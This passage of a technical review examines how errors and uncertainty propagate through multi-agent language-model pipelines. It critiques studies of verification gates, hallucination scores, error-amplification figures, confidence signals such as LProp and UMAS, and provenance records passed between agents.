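| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment compares correcting errors with not correcting them, so it doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it. Its reports therefore came from the same process as the reports with no check, and the 2.3-point difference between them is presumably chance variation between runs. To test timing, the experiment would need an end check that can send a report back for revision.

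The same point weakens the reported drop in quality. The drop from 4.44 to 3.93 is measured against the pipeline with the end check. Measured against the pipeline without checks, the drop is from 4.16 to 3.93, which is smaller than the difference between the two baselines. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a coherent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a gap in it. Such gaps occurred in 87 of the 266 errors that the gates caught (32.7%), where the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not carry the correction forward.

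The gates also compared each number with reference values, which a working pipeline would not have. This explains why only one of their 266 interventions was applied to a correct figure. A gate in use would have to find the right figure in the filing, and would presumably miss more errors and flag more correct figures. As the break-even condition for gates showed, even a modest rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit when most inputs are right. The survival rate of 16.2% is best read as the result of correction when the gate already has the correct values.

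### Escape rates and the four-state model

Singh and Pawar call the share of errors that a gate fails to catch its escape rate. The three gates had escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Their model treats the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's chances at the next step depend only on its present form, so they multiply the three rates to predict survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

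The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that changed format along the way, but the published counts suggest larger problems with the rates and with multiplying them.

Each escape rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text when the gate ran. Counting only the errors that remained would give different rates.

| Gate after | Altered figures still in the text | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Published escape rate | Escape rate among those still in the text |
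|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

Errors are still hardest to catch in the Writer's prose. But the gate there caught more than 40% of the errors it could have caught, so the claim that nearly 90% are unrecoverable by that stage is wrong.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that a gate is as likely to catch an error that earlier gates missed as any other error. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. The other two caught only five of those 85, while the model predicts about 48. The likely reason is that all three gates were the same program with the same weaknesses, such as failing to match "71200" with "$71.2B". Repeating an identical check adds little, as does adding copies of one reviewer.

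The second gate may still have been useful. Nearly all of the 179 errors it flagged were ones that the first gate had already flagged and the Analyst had kept. Between the Analyst's text and the Writer's, the number of altered figures fell by 65% with gates and by 29% without them, so repeating a correction may have made the next agent more likely to follow it. Singh and Pawar recommend placing a gate before the first transformation if a designer can use only one. The counts support this, since that gate caught almost all the errors the system caught, but Singh and Pawar did not test a pipeline with only the first gate.

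### Errors that agents make by themselves

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) instead followed errors that the agents made on their own. A Planner answers a multiple-choice question, an Executor solves it after seeing the Planner's answer, and a Critic reviews both answers and gives its own. Since every question has a known answer, Barrak could record at each step whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or changed a right one to a wrong one. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions covering programming, logic and standardized exams.

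Barrak reports, for example, that Claude as Executor had a repair rate of 10.01%. This rate is a share of all cases, whereas the repair rate *r* in the previous section is a share of wrong inputs only. Barrak describes the rates as totals for all experiments, but they fit only the exam questions, a benchmark called AGIEval. Combined with the number of Planner errors on those questions, they give a full account of 2,104 runs.

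| After the | Wrong answers | Repaired by this agent | Spoiled by this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 377 (17.9%) | – | – |
| Executor | 287 (13.6%) | 101 | 11 |
| Critic | 228 (10.8%) | 78 | 19 |

The last row agrees with the final accuracy that Barrak reports. Executors and Critics each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received, and together they spoiled about 0.8% of the right ones. If those rates stayed constant, the share of wrong answers would eventually settle at about 3%. The rates probably wouldn't stay constant, because the errors that remain after several attempts tend to be the hard ones.

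Errors faded in Barrak's experiment, while most of the errors Singh and Pawar planted survived when nothing checked them. This is probably because Barrak's later agents could solve the question again, whereas Singh and Pawar's had no filing to consult.

Dividing repairs by the number of wrong inputs also changes the results for individual models. Claude as Executor repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, and Gemini about one in seven. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector. But Gemini was also the Planner in two of its three pipelines as Executor, so it was reviewing wrong answers from the same model. Claude reviewed answers from its own model in only one of its three pipelines as Executor.

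Barrak's other main finding is that structured handoffs, in which every agent passes on its output in a validated and consistent format, greatly improve accuracy. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions was 61.4% in a simple pipeline and 97.6% in the structured one. But nearly all of that gain must come from something other than the handoff, perhaps the instructions or the required answer format. Claude on its own scored 53.5% on the same questions, and its first answers as Planner in the structured pipeline were already 96.1% correct before any handoff.

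### A falling hallucination score

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a longer text can be partly false, and different measures of how much is false can move in different directions. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had models write about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to black holes, and pass their answers to the next agent for improvement. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, not just the most recent one.

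To calculate their hallucination score, they split a text into single factual claims. A program measures how similar each claim is to a list of verified facts, and a model judges whether the claim has support. The score is a weighted average of the two and falls between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false. They report factual accuracy separately, as the agreement between the claims and the verified facts.

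In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues explain this mismatch by following individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
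| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected (a sound claim distorted or removed) | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score just as correcting it does, but it leaves the reader with less information. A chain of cautious editing agents can therefore improve its score by cutting claims.

In the main comparison, the averages for each model and each position show that GPT-5.3 always came first and Llama always came last in the three-agent chains. Some of the fall could reflect this change of model rather than the rewriting. When a smaller analysis varied the order, the final score depended strongly on which model came last.

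| Last agent | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 allows a fairer comparison because it appears in both positions. Its average hallucination score was 0.418 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.79. So rewriting seems to lower the score even for the same model, but without making the text more accurate. Accuracy may have fallen in the main experiment because the chain ended with Llama.

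The choice of measure can decide which system ranks higher. A single agent with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352 against 0.272) but higher accuracy (0.815 against 0.769). Jamshidi and colleagues also announced runs with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but report no separate results for either. Their findings therefore concern natural errors in short chains.

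### The 17-fold amplification figure

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that "independent" teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. The first figure seems to mean that independent teams produced 17 times as many wrong results as a single agent.

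*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how easily that reading arises. It proves a theorem about the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's, and cites the two figures next to it. The theorem applies the product rule to *n* agents with separate subtasks, where the whole job fails if any agent fails. The job's failure rate is then at most *n* times a single agent's, so a ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents.

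The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in each run's logs. These factors are meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures cause. The ratio of failure rates is a separate measure, the task-level factor, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3.

Their own results rule out the popular reading. On the four benchmarks for which they give average scores in the text, single agents failed between 37% and 68% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail at most 2.7 times as often as a single agent. The highest ratio among these was 1.9, on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, where independent teams failed 83% of tasks and single agents 43%. In financial analysis, a centralized team failed less often than a single agent, 37% against 65%.

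The independent agents also don't pass errors to each other, because they exchange no messages. Each sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the results without comparing them, so a mistake can remain in the combined output. In a centralized team, the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. The comparison between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore about whether anything checks the results, and it provides no evidence about how errors travel from agent to agent.

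### Reporting an error counted as making one

Studies of faulty agents place one bad agent in a team and measure how much the team's work suffers. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how an experiment with this design produced a false alarm. In the experiment, a planner agent writes a trip itinerary, a booking agent arranges flights and hotels, and an advisor agent covers weather and dining. The booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination and tell it to repeat that destination in every update. This error is more persistent than most natural ones, since an ordinary agent can drop a mistake when somebody points it out.

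In June 2026, Rodrigues reported that sharing every agent's output with its teammates raised the team's hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and called the effect contamination. In a later, unpublished version of the experiment, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. In that version, GPT-4o-mini compared each output with six facts about the trip, such as the destination, airport and dates, and the score was the share of those facts that it judged the output to contradict.

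The words "any statement" make the score include errors that an agent mentions but doesn't adopt. For example, a planner may write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The planner has noticed the error and kept the right destination, yet the judge counts the mention of Lisbon as a hallucination. Sharing messages gives agents more errors to report, so the score rises even if no agent adopts any of them.

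Rodrigues had three other models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, relabel all 1,832 saved outputs and used the majority label. For each fact, the models decided whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. For teams running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the results for asserted and attributed wrong values were very different.

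| Average share of the six facts | No messages | All outputs shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The small fall in asserted errors could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval, −0.046 to +0.004, includes zero. Of the 50 outputs from planners or advisors that had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to somebody else, one gave the right destination, and none adopted the wrong one. When the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 such outputs adopted the wrong destination. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. The outputs behind the original preprint can't be rescored because those runs saved only the judge's summaries.

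A short calculation shows how large the false effect can get. The wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and the airport. The planner and the advisor write five of every eight scored outputs. If every one of those outputs mentions both wrong values, the score rises by

(2/6) × (5/8) = 0.208.

The teammates' reports of the wrong city and airport raised it by 0.204. The experiment therefore produced almost the largest possible false signal, even though no Haiku teammate adopted the wrong city or airport.

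The new scores also have weaknesses. No human has yet checked the labels, and the comparison includes only ten trials with shared messages. The score does respond to real errors, since teams without planted errors asserted wrong values at a rate of only 0.005. But nearly all of the difference between teams with and without planted errors comes from the booking agent repeating what was in its instructions, so it doesn't prove that the judges would notice a teammate adopting the error.

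Later runs also gave mixed results. In 40 new trials per condition, sharing messages lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if two Claude judges had to agree on an error, but raised it by 0.016 if one judge was enough. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, sharing lowered the asserted rate from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to another. The Opus runs had 16 trials per condition, and both judges were Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the agents. In all these runs, any increase in the asserted rate was far smaller than the 0.265 the first judge had found.

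The agents in this experiment had a good chance of resisting the error because their task named the right destination and their instructions asked them to flag discrepancies. In the new trials, agents still reported conflicts without being asked to, but they had the correct destination in their context in every condition. An agent that received only the wrong city would have no conflict to report. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' tests of REPA, an error that reached only one agent did far less damage than one that reached all of them.

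The same scoring problem can arise in any test that searches for an altered value without checking how the text uses it. If a report in Singh and Pawar's gated pipeline mentioned $71.2 billion only to reject it, a simple search for that number would count the error as having survived.

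## Experiments on passing uncertainty to the next agent

In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, a script inserted the wrong figures, so no agent had any uncertainty about them to pass on. A model that makes its own mistake may first have been uncertain between two answers, and a handoff could include some information about that uncertainty. Researchers have worked with four forms of this information: a number, hedged wording, a list of the answers that remain possible, and a representation taken from the model's internal state.

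### Four ways to pass on doubt

The contract agent from the invented example could pass on its 55–45 split between two dates in any of the four forms.

| Signal | What the next agent gets | What it leaves out | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 16 March, 0.55 | The other date and the reason for the doubt | Plain text if the model states it, otherwise token probabilities or repeated runs |
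| Hedged words | "Probably 16 March, but the cover page differs" | The exact odds, and any doubt the agent didn't mention | Plain text |
| List of alternatives | 16 March (0.55), 3 March (0.45) | Why each date is plausible, and any date not on the list | Repeated runs, or the model's scores for a fixed set of answers |
| Internal state | A few dozen numbers computed from the model's activations | Anything a person could read | The model's hidden states and a receiver trained on them |

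The easiest way to put a number on an agent's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. The harness can also calculate one from the token probabilities, the odds the model gave to each piece of text it wrote. A third way is semantic entropy, which involves running the agent many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and applying the entropy formula to the group sizes. Semantic entropy works with any model, but the experiments below needed ten or twenty runs per question.

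Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to estimate properties such as the model's uncertainty from these numbers.

Shi and colleagues argue that a single number can show that an output is risky but often can't show why. A search that finds too little calls for another search, and an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, but a score of 0.55 could mean either. A written explanation can name the problem, but it depends on how it is phrased and includes only the doubts the model wrote down.

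### Recovering the sender's doubt

Shi and colleagues compared three of these signals, leaving out the list of alternatives. Their upstream agent ran on Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, and answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources. Given only the question, the agent wrote a web query, read the titles and snippets of the results, and answered. The researchers repeated this 20 times per question and labelled a question uncertain if the 20 answers had high semantic entropy. A trained predictor, standing in for the downstream agent, then inferred that label from one final answer and its attached signal.

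| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a number | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state signal | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone gave little indication of how uncertain the model was. HotpotQA's difficulty rating would not have helped much either, because across 600 questions the model gave about eight different answers per question whether the rating was easy, medium or hard.

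The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In that same count, 79% of questions were highly uncertain. If the predictor faced a similar mix, labeling every question highly uncertain would have been 79% accurate, which beats the first two rows and matches the third. AUROC is more reliable here because it doesn't depend on the mix.

The comparison also doesn't show that a single number carries too little information. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they produced their score, but it can't have been the semantic entropy of the 20 answers, since that would have reproduced the labels almost perfectly. The predictor that reads the hidden state must also output a number, because its AUROC of 0.874 couldn't be calculated otherwise. The upstream agent could run that predictor and send the result, and a reader would then do equally well at this task without the hidden state. The test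 therefore shows that their particular score was poor. Testing whether a richer signal helps would require a task where the reader has to decide how to act on the uncertainty, for example by searching again or asking the user.

The labels also have a weakness, because they record whether a model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. Shi and colleagues chose a small model because its answers vary on many questions but not all, and they expected a stronger model's answers to vary much less. A strong model's most dangerous errors may be the ones it repeats every time, which this test would count as safe. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many questions were in the test set.

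### How well stated confidence separates right from wrong

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, tested uncertainty signals against actual errors. It compared its own system with several others, including AUQ, in which an agent puts its confidence and the reasons for it into words, keeps both in memory, and thinks again before acting if its confidence is low.

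With Mistral-7B as the model, the resulting confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on three of four benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.42 on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 0.40 on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) and 0.37 on mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On BoolQ, 66.5% of all answers were right, but only 62.7% of the half that AUQ rated least risky were. With Qwen3-8B, the confidence was somewhat informative on all four benchmarks, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70. Both models are small, and the figures come from one method of asking, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models state their confidence.

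AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, and calibration is easier to fix. In another test, Shi and colleagues used 103 to 123 questions with known answers to fit a two-parameter curve that converted each method's risk scores into failure probabilities. Such a curve can correct a model whose confidence is 95% when its accuracy is 75%, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't fix the ranking of Mistral's scores. Reversing the order would have helped on three benchmarks and hurt on the fourth, HotpotQA, where the AUROC was 0.60.

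That second test also checked whether hidden states predict wrong answers or only wavering. On HotpotQA, a probe-like reader of hidden states had an AUROC of 0.81 with one Qwen model and 0.90 with another, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for semantic entropy over ten extra runs. On StrategyQA, the reader had 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.69. Hidden states seem to contain information about errors, but the comparison favored the reader. It was trained on 512 questions with known answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need, and it could also use extra sampled runs.

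### LProp and the cost of detail

Shi and colleagues built LProp around a trade-off between a score, which is short but leaves out the alternatives, and a full written account, which includes them but lengthens the next agent's input. If every agent adds an account and passes on the earlier ones, the last agent has to read them all.

LProp sends a compact list instead. For each candidate answer, it passes on a probability and 64 numbers distilled from the hidden state that the upstream model had when it considered that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

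new weight ∝ [(1 − *α*) × inherited probability + *α* × probability from the new evidence] × exp(*ρ*).

The network sets *α*, the share of trust that goes to the new evidence, and *ρ*, a separate adjustment for each candidate. In the contract case, suppose a later email mentions "our agreement of 3 March". If *α* is 0 and *ρ* is 1 for 3 March and 0 for 16 March, the probability of 3 March rises from 45% to 69%.

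In one recorded run, the upstream model gave D a 92% probability on a multiple-choice statistics question and gave the right answer, B, only 5%. A separate solver then worked the problem, showing its reasoning, and a checker reviewed the solution. LProp raised B's probability to 77% and then to 87%. A message reading "D, 92% sure" would not have mentioned B. Shi and colleagues picked this run afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

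The main tests split the evidence between two roles. On BoolQ, for example, the sender read the first third of a passage, and the receiver got the other two thirds in turn, plus whatever the sender passed on. The handoff varied while the evidence stayed fixed. These are the numbers of correct final answers with Qwen3-8B.

| What the receiver got from the sender | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | MMLU mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
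|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's answer, left unchanged | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Probabilities only, with a differently built receiver | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| Summary of the sender's evidence in 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and hidden-state numbers (LProp) | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

LProp came first on every benchmark, but a short text summary came close. Over all 2,306 questions, LProp got 203 more right than the sender did, and the summary got 168 more, or 83% of LProp's gain. Some of the gap may be noise. On BoolQ, LProp beat the summary by 15 questions, but two trained versions of LProp differed by 9. The other version, used in the paper's main results, got 831 right.

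In the two rows with probabilities only, both receivers got the same information from the sender, but one answered 38 more BoolQ questions correctly than the other. How the receiver uses a probability can matter as much as sending more information with it.

It is also unclear how much of LProp's gain comes from passing on the sender's uncertainty. The sender's hidden state is computed after the sender reads the private passage, so it may carry facts from that passage as well as uncertainty about the answer. The text summary states such facts in words. By the data-processing argument, any channel that passes on evidence should help a reader who lacks it, even if the channel carries no information about confidence.

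A list of alternatives helps only if the right answer is on it. On BoolQ, where the list is always "yes" and "no", LProp repaired 182 of the sender's 291 wrong answers. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four sampled answers, it repaired 21 of 267, because it can't choose an answer that the sender never produced.

LProp used fewer tokens than every other method in the token comparison. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it used 578 per question, compared with 4,733 for AUQ. LProp's count excludes training, which required 4,096 labelled questions on BoolQ and 512 on each of the other datasets. The comparison also omits the 128-token summary, which would be the most useful baseline for a designer because a fixed length limit already prevents much of the growth that LProp is meant to avoid.

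### When a number no longer refers to the same thing

A confidence score can mislead even when it is passed on unchanged. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed how such signals move between models, components and people. They argue that a signal is meaningful only with its context: what it is about, its intended use, where it is available, whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. Software usually passes on the value and leaves the context implicit.

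Suppose the contract agent sends its date with a confidence of 0.55. The second agent is 99% sure of its arithmetic, so it attaches 0.99 to the deadline. The third agent takes 0.99 as the chance that the client can safely withdraw until 15 April. Each number was accurate for what it described, but the third agent applied one of them to something else, an error Xia and colleagues call object drift.

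They distinguish it from semantic drift, in which restating a signal changes its meaning. An agent might turn 0.55 into "probably", and the next might read "probably" as 0.8. In role mismatch, an agent puts a signal made for one use to a more demanding one. A score good enough for choosing which letters a lawyer should spot-check may not be good enough for deciding which go out unread.

Structured messages are at risk of what Xia and colleagues call structural flattening. An upstream agent might record that the date is doubtful while the parties' names and the fee are certain. If the next component merges these into a single score for the whole record, the score still reflects some doubt, but the reader can no longer tell that the doubt is about the date. A field called date_confidence would preserve that information better than one called confidence.

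The survey classifies published systems and doesn't measure how often these failures occur. Its analysis suggests that more expressive uncertainty signals can be harder to pass on. Almost any interface can carry a bare score, but intervals, sets of possibilities and structured diagnoses need a receiver built to interpret them.

### One score for a whole run

Some methods estimate the uncertainty of the whole run instead of passing uncertainty to the next agent, usually so that a person or a control program can reject the result. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to how far the reasoning has drifted and how well it fits the agent's observations, then combines the results. UProp splits each decision's uncertainty into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions. It estimates the inherited part by sampling other ways the run could have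 gone.

Neither SAUP nor UProp did well in the LProp tests. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, SAUP's AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 and UProp's from 0.45 to 0.65. But Shi and colleagues, who ran the tests, were comparing these methods with their own. Because neither method revises answers, they also added a final step in which the agent saw its uncertainty estimate and thought again. UProp's sampling used about 4,500 tokens per BoolQ question with Qwen3-8B, compared with about 1,600 for SAUP.

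Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, designed a score for teams of agents that needs no extra model calls. They start from the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its own response. This confidence *c* is always negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. When an agent revises its answer after reading its peers, UMAS first calculates how far to trust the revision:

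trust = 1 − average of *σ*((*c* of the peer − *c* of the agent before) / *c* of the agent before).

The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the average runs over all the peers. UMAS then mixes the old and new confidence:

updated *c* = (1 − trust) × old *c* + trust × new *c*.

In an invented example, an agent with a confidence of −10 reads one peer's message and writes a new answer with a confidence of −4. If the peer's confidence was −5, trust is 0.62 and the agent's updated confidence is −6.3. If the peer's confidence was −20, trust is 0.27 and the updated confidence is −8.4. The same new answer raises the agent's confidence less when the peer was less confident. The final score for the run is the average over all agents and rounds.

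The formula never reaches full trust in credible peers, although Li and colleagues describe that as one end of the scale. Both confidences are negative, so the fraction inside *σ* can't fall below −1, and trust can't rise above 0.73. An agent's old confidence therefore keeps at least 27% of the weight.

The experiments tested the score on debates and on DyLAN, a system that changes which agents are on the team during a run. The five benchmarks covered general knowledge, medicine, programming and two kinds of mathematics.

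| Average AUROC | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the final answer | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.627 | 0.615 |
| Probability, averaged over the whole run | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| The same with peer trust (UMAS) | 0.749 | 0.740 |

Counting earlier steps produced most of the gain over the final answer's own probability, and the peer weighting added a smaller amount. Liu and colleagues similarly found that adding in the upstream risks produced most of the improvement in PropUQ-MAS.

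The first row matters more for handoffs. Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on these teams, although it had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.83 for single agents in the LProp paper. The models and tasks differ, but inherited errors are also a plausible reason for the drop. Each time the last agent is rerun, it gets the same messages from its peers, so its samples can all repeat an error from those messages without disagreeing, as the copies of the deadline agent would.

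A simpler weakness of the UMAS score is that it adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens, so a long answer looks less confident than a short one. A version that corrects for length did worse on the final answer, with averages of 0.585 and 0.535, so length may itself be a sign of trouble. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the peer weighting is a heuristic and doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so a team that confidently shares one mistake will get a good score. They also report that using the score to choose among the team's answers raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on specific tasks.

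### Whether the reader acts on a warning

There is much less evidence on whether a signal changes what the downstream agent does. In a separate comparison of several language models, Shi and colleagues report that downstream overconfidence fell in every model when the handoff included an uncertainty signal. They don't explain how they measured overconfidence or what form the signal took. Lower overconfidence isn't always an improvement, because a downstream agent could become less overconfident by lowering its confidence in everything it received, without getting better at picking out the wrong inputs.

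The reader in their main experiment was a predictor that labelled questions and took no action. LProp's receiver does revise answers, but it is a network trained to do so. Neither test shows whether an ordinary agent that reads "this date is doubtful" will open the contract to check.

AUQ comes closer, because low confidence makes the agent reconsider before it acts. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, it scored 0.513 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while SAUP, UProp and a similar method scored between 0.429 and 0.457. On BoolQ it came last, with 74.8% of answers correct, compared with 75.7% to 78.7% for the others. All the agents had an uncertainty estimate and a chance to reflect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warning.

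Xia and colleagues cite evidence that hedged wording can reduce human readers' overreliance and improve their accuracy by prompting them to verify uncertain answers. They also describe debate systems that attach a confidence value to each answer so that other agents can weigh it, and protocols in which agents list what they still don't know. They don't report whether the confidence values improved the answers. The Mistral results are a reason for caution, because if doubtful answers are right more often than confident ones, weighting a debate by confidence gives more weight to the less accurate answers.

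Having no rule for acting on uncertainty may be as large a problem as having no signal of it. Xia and colleagues note that one system may use a confidence score to filter results, another may use the same score to choose a stronger model, and a third may use it to stop the run, with no stated reason why the score suits any of these uses. The contract agents would need a rule such as "if two dates remain possible, use the earlier deadline", which a confidence value doesn't provide.

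### The objection to internal-state signals

Hidden-state signals are harder for people to interpret than written notes. Someone investigating a wrong client letter can understand "cover page differs" in a log, but not 64 numbers per candidate. The signals also require access to the model's internals and a receiver built for them, which rules out many commercial models and most chains that mix models from different companies.

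Shi and colleagues accept both points. They see the hidden-state signal as one option for cases where scores and text lose too much information, not as a replacement for them. They consider scores and text sufficient when the risk is simple or easy to describe. They recommend pairing the signal with a readable summary or a fixed rule for recovery when people need to inspect the system.

The LProp results suggest that those cases are narrow. If the designer has to include a readable summary anyway, the hidden state is useful only for what it adds to that summary. In the table above, LProp got 35 more of the 2,306 answers right than the 128-token summary did, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The sender and receiver used the same model, and the receiver was trained for each task.

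A mismatch between sender and receiver could do more damage than that. When Shi and colleagues replaced the hidden-state numbers with random noise, accuracy fell below that of the sender's unrevised answers on three of the four benchmarks. On StrategyQA, 279 answers were right, compared with 313 of the sender's unrevised answers. Replacing the upstream model without refitting the receiver could do similar damage, even though it wouldn't produce pure noise, and nobody reading the messages would notice the change. An agent that receives plain English doesn't need refitting when the model that wrote it changes.

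## Experiments on passing sources and fixed formats

An upstream agent can also pass on where a claim came from. In the contract example, a confidence of 0.55 gives the deadline agent a reason to doubt the date, while "signature page; cover page differs" shows it where to check. Such a note can get lost between agents, cite a source that doesn't support the claim, or have no effect on the agent that reads it.

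### Five agents with and without a source record

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and were all labelled "not enough info", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Every agent was asked to write a concise verified summary for the next agent, but none could verify anything. In the text-only version, an agent received only its predecessor's summary. In the other version, it received a structured record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return these fields as JSON.

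The agents ran on five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the same-model chains, one model filled all five positions. The mixed chain always used the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. The published percentages are consistent with 500 claims, each run three times.

Cao and Dou measured change with a small model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They counted an output as equivalent to the original claim if the model estimated that each followed from the other.

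| Outputs equivalent to the original claim | After the first agent | After the fifth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 74.73% | 62.67% |
| Same model, with record | 98.07% | 96.95% |
| Mixed chain, text only | 93.53% | 31.33% |
| Mixed chain, with record | 100.00% | 95.73% |

The record also led agents to add fewer unsupported details. At the end of the mixed chain, these details made up an average of 59% of a text-only output, compared with 3% of an output with a record.

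Cao and Dou conclude that provenance helps agents preserve a claim's meaning. But the record that supplied the provenance also gave the claim its own field, which an agent could fill by copying. A text-only agent had to write a "summary" of what was often a single sentence, which encourages rephrasing. Through the first three stages of the mixed chain with records, the measured distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, so the agents were probably copying the claim word for word.

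The results for the first agent also suggest that the format itself accounted for much of the record's advantage. In the same-model chains, that advantage was 34.3 percentage points after the fifth agent, but 23.3 of those points, about two thirds, were already there after the first agent, before any handoff between agents.

In the mixed chain, the advantage grew from 6.5 to 64.4 points along the chain. But more than half of the text-only loss came at one position, where Mistral took over from Llama and the equivalent share fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Because the order never changed, the data can't show whether the cause was Mistral itself or its late place in the chain.

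Two more versions would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the source information: a JSON record that contains only the claim, and plain text followed by a sentence about the source. Cao and Dou leave testing single components to future work.

Their measure also rewards copying even when it doesn't help the reader. An agent that passes on a false claim word for word gets a perfect score. If a text-only agent corrects the claim from memory, the output counts as a contradiction, and if it adds a fair warning that nobody has verified the claim, that may count as a change. Cao and Dou acknowledge that contradicting an unsupported claim isn't necessarily an error. Their experiment has no final decision that an agent could get right or wrong, so it can't show whether the record leads to better decisions.

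### Keeping the record intact

The agents didn't always return the full record. An output passed the check for completeness if it was valid JSON, contained the same support status, source and evidence that the agent had received, and had a correct history. In the mixed chain, only 64.60% of Mistral's outputs passed, compared with 99.93% for Granite, the next agent. The check compared each output only with what that agent had received, so Granite could pass without restoring information that was already missing.

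Whole chains passed less often than single stages. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains could have passed at every stage. In the same-model chains, between 84.3% and 93.6% of outputs passed at each stage, so between 52% and 84% of chains must have passed at all five. The share is higher if the failures were concentrated in the same chains.

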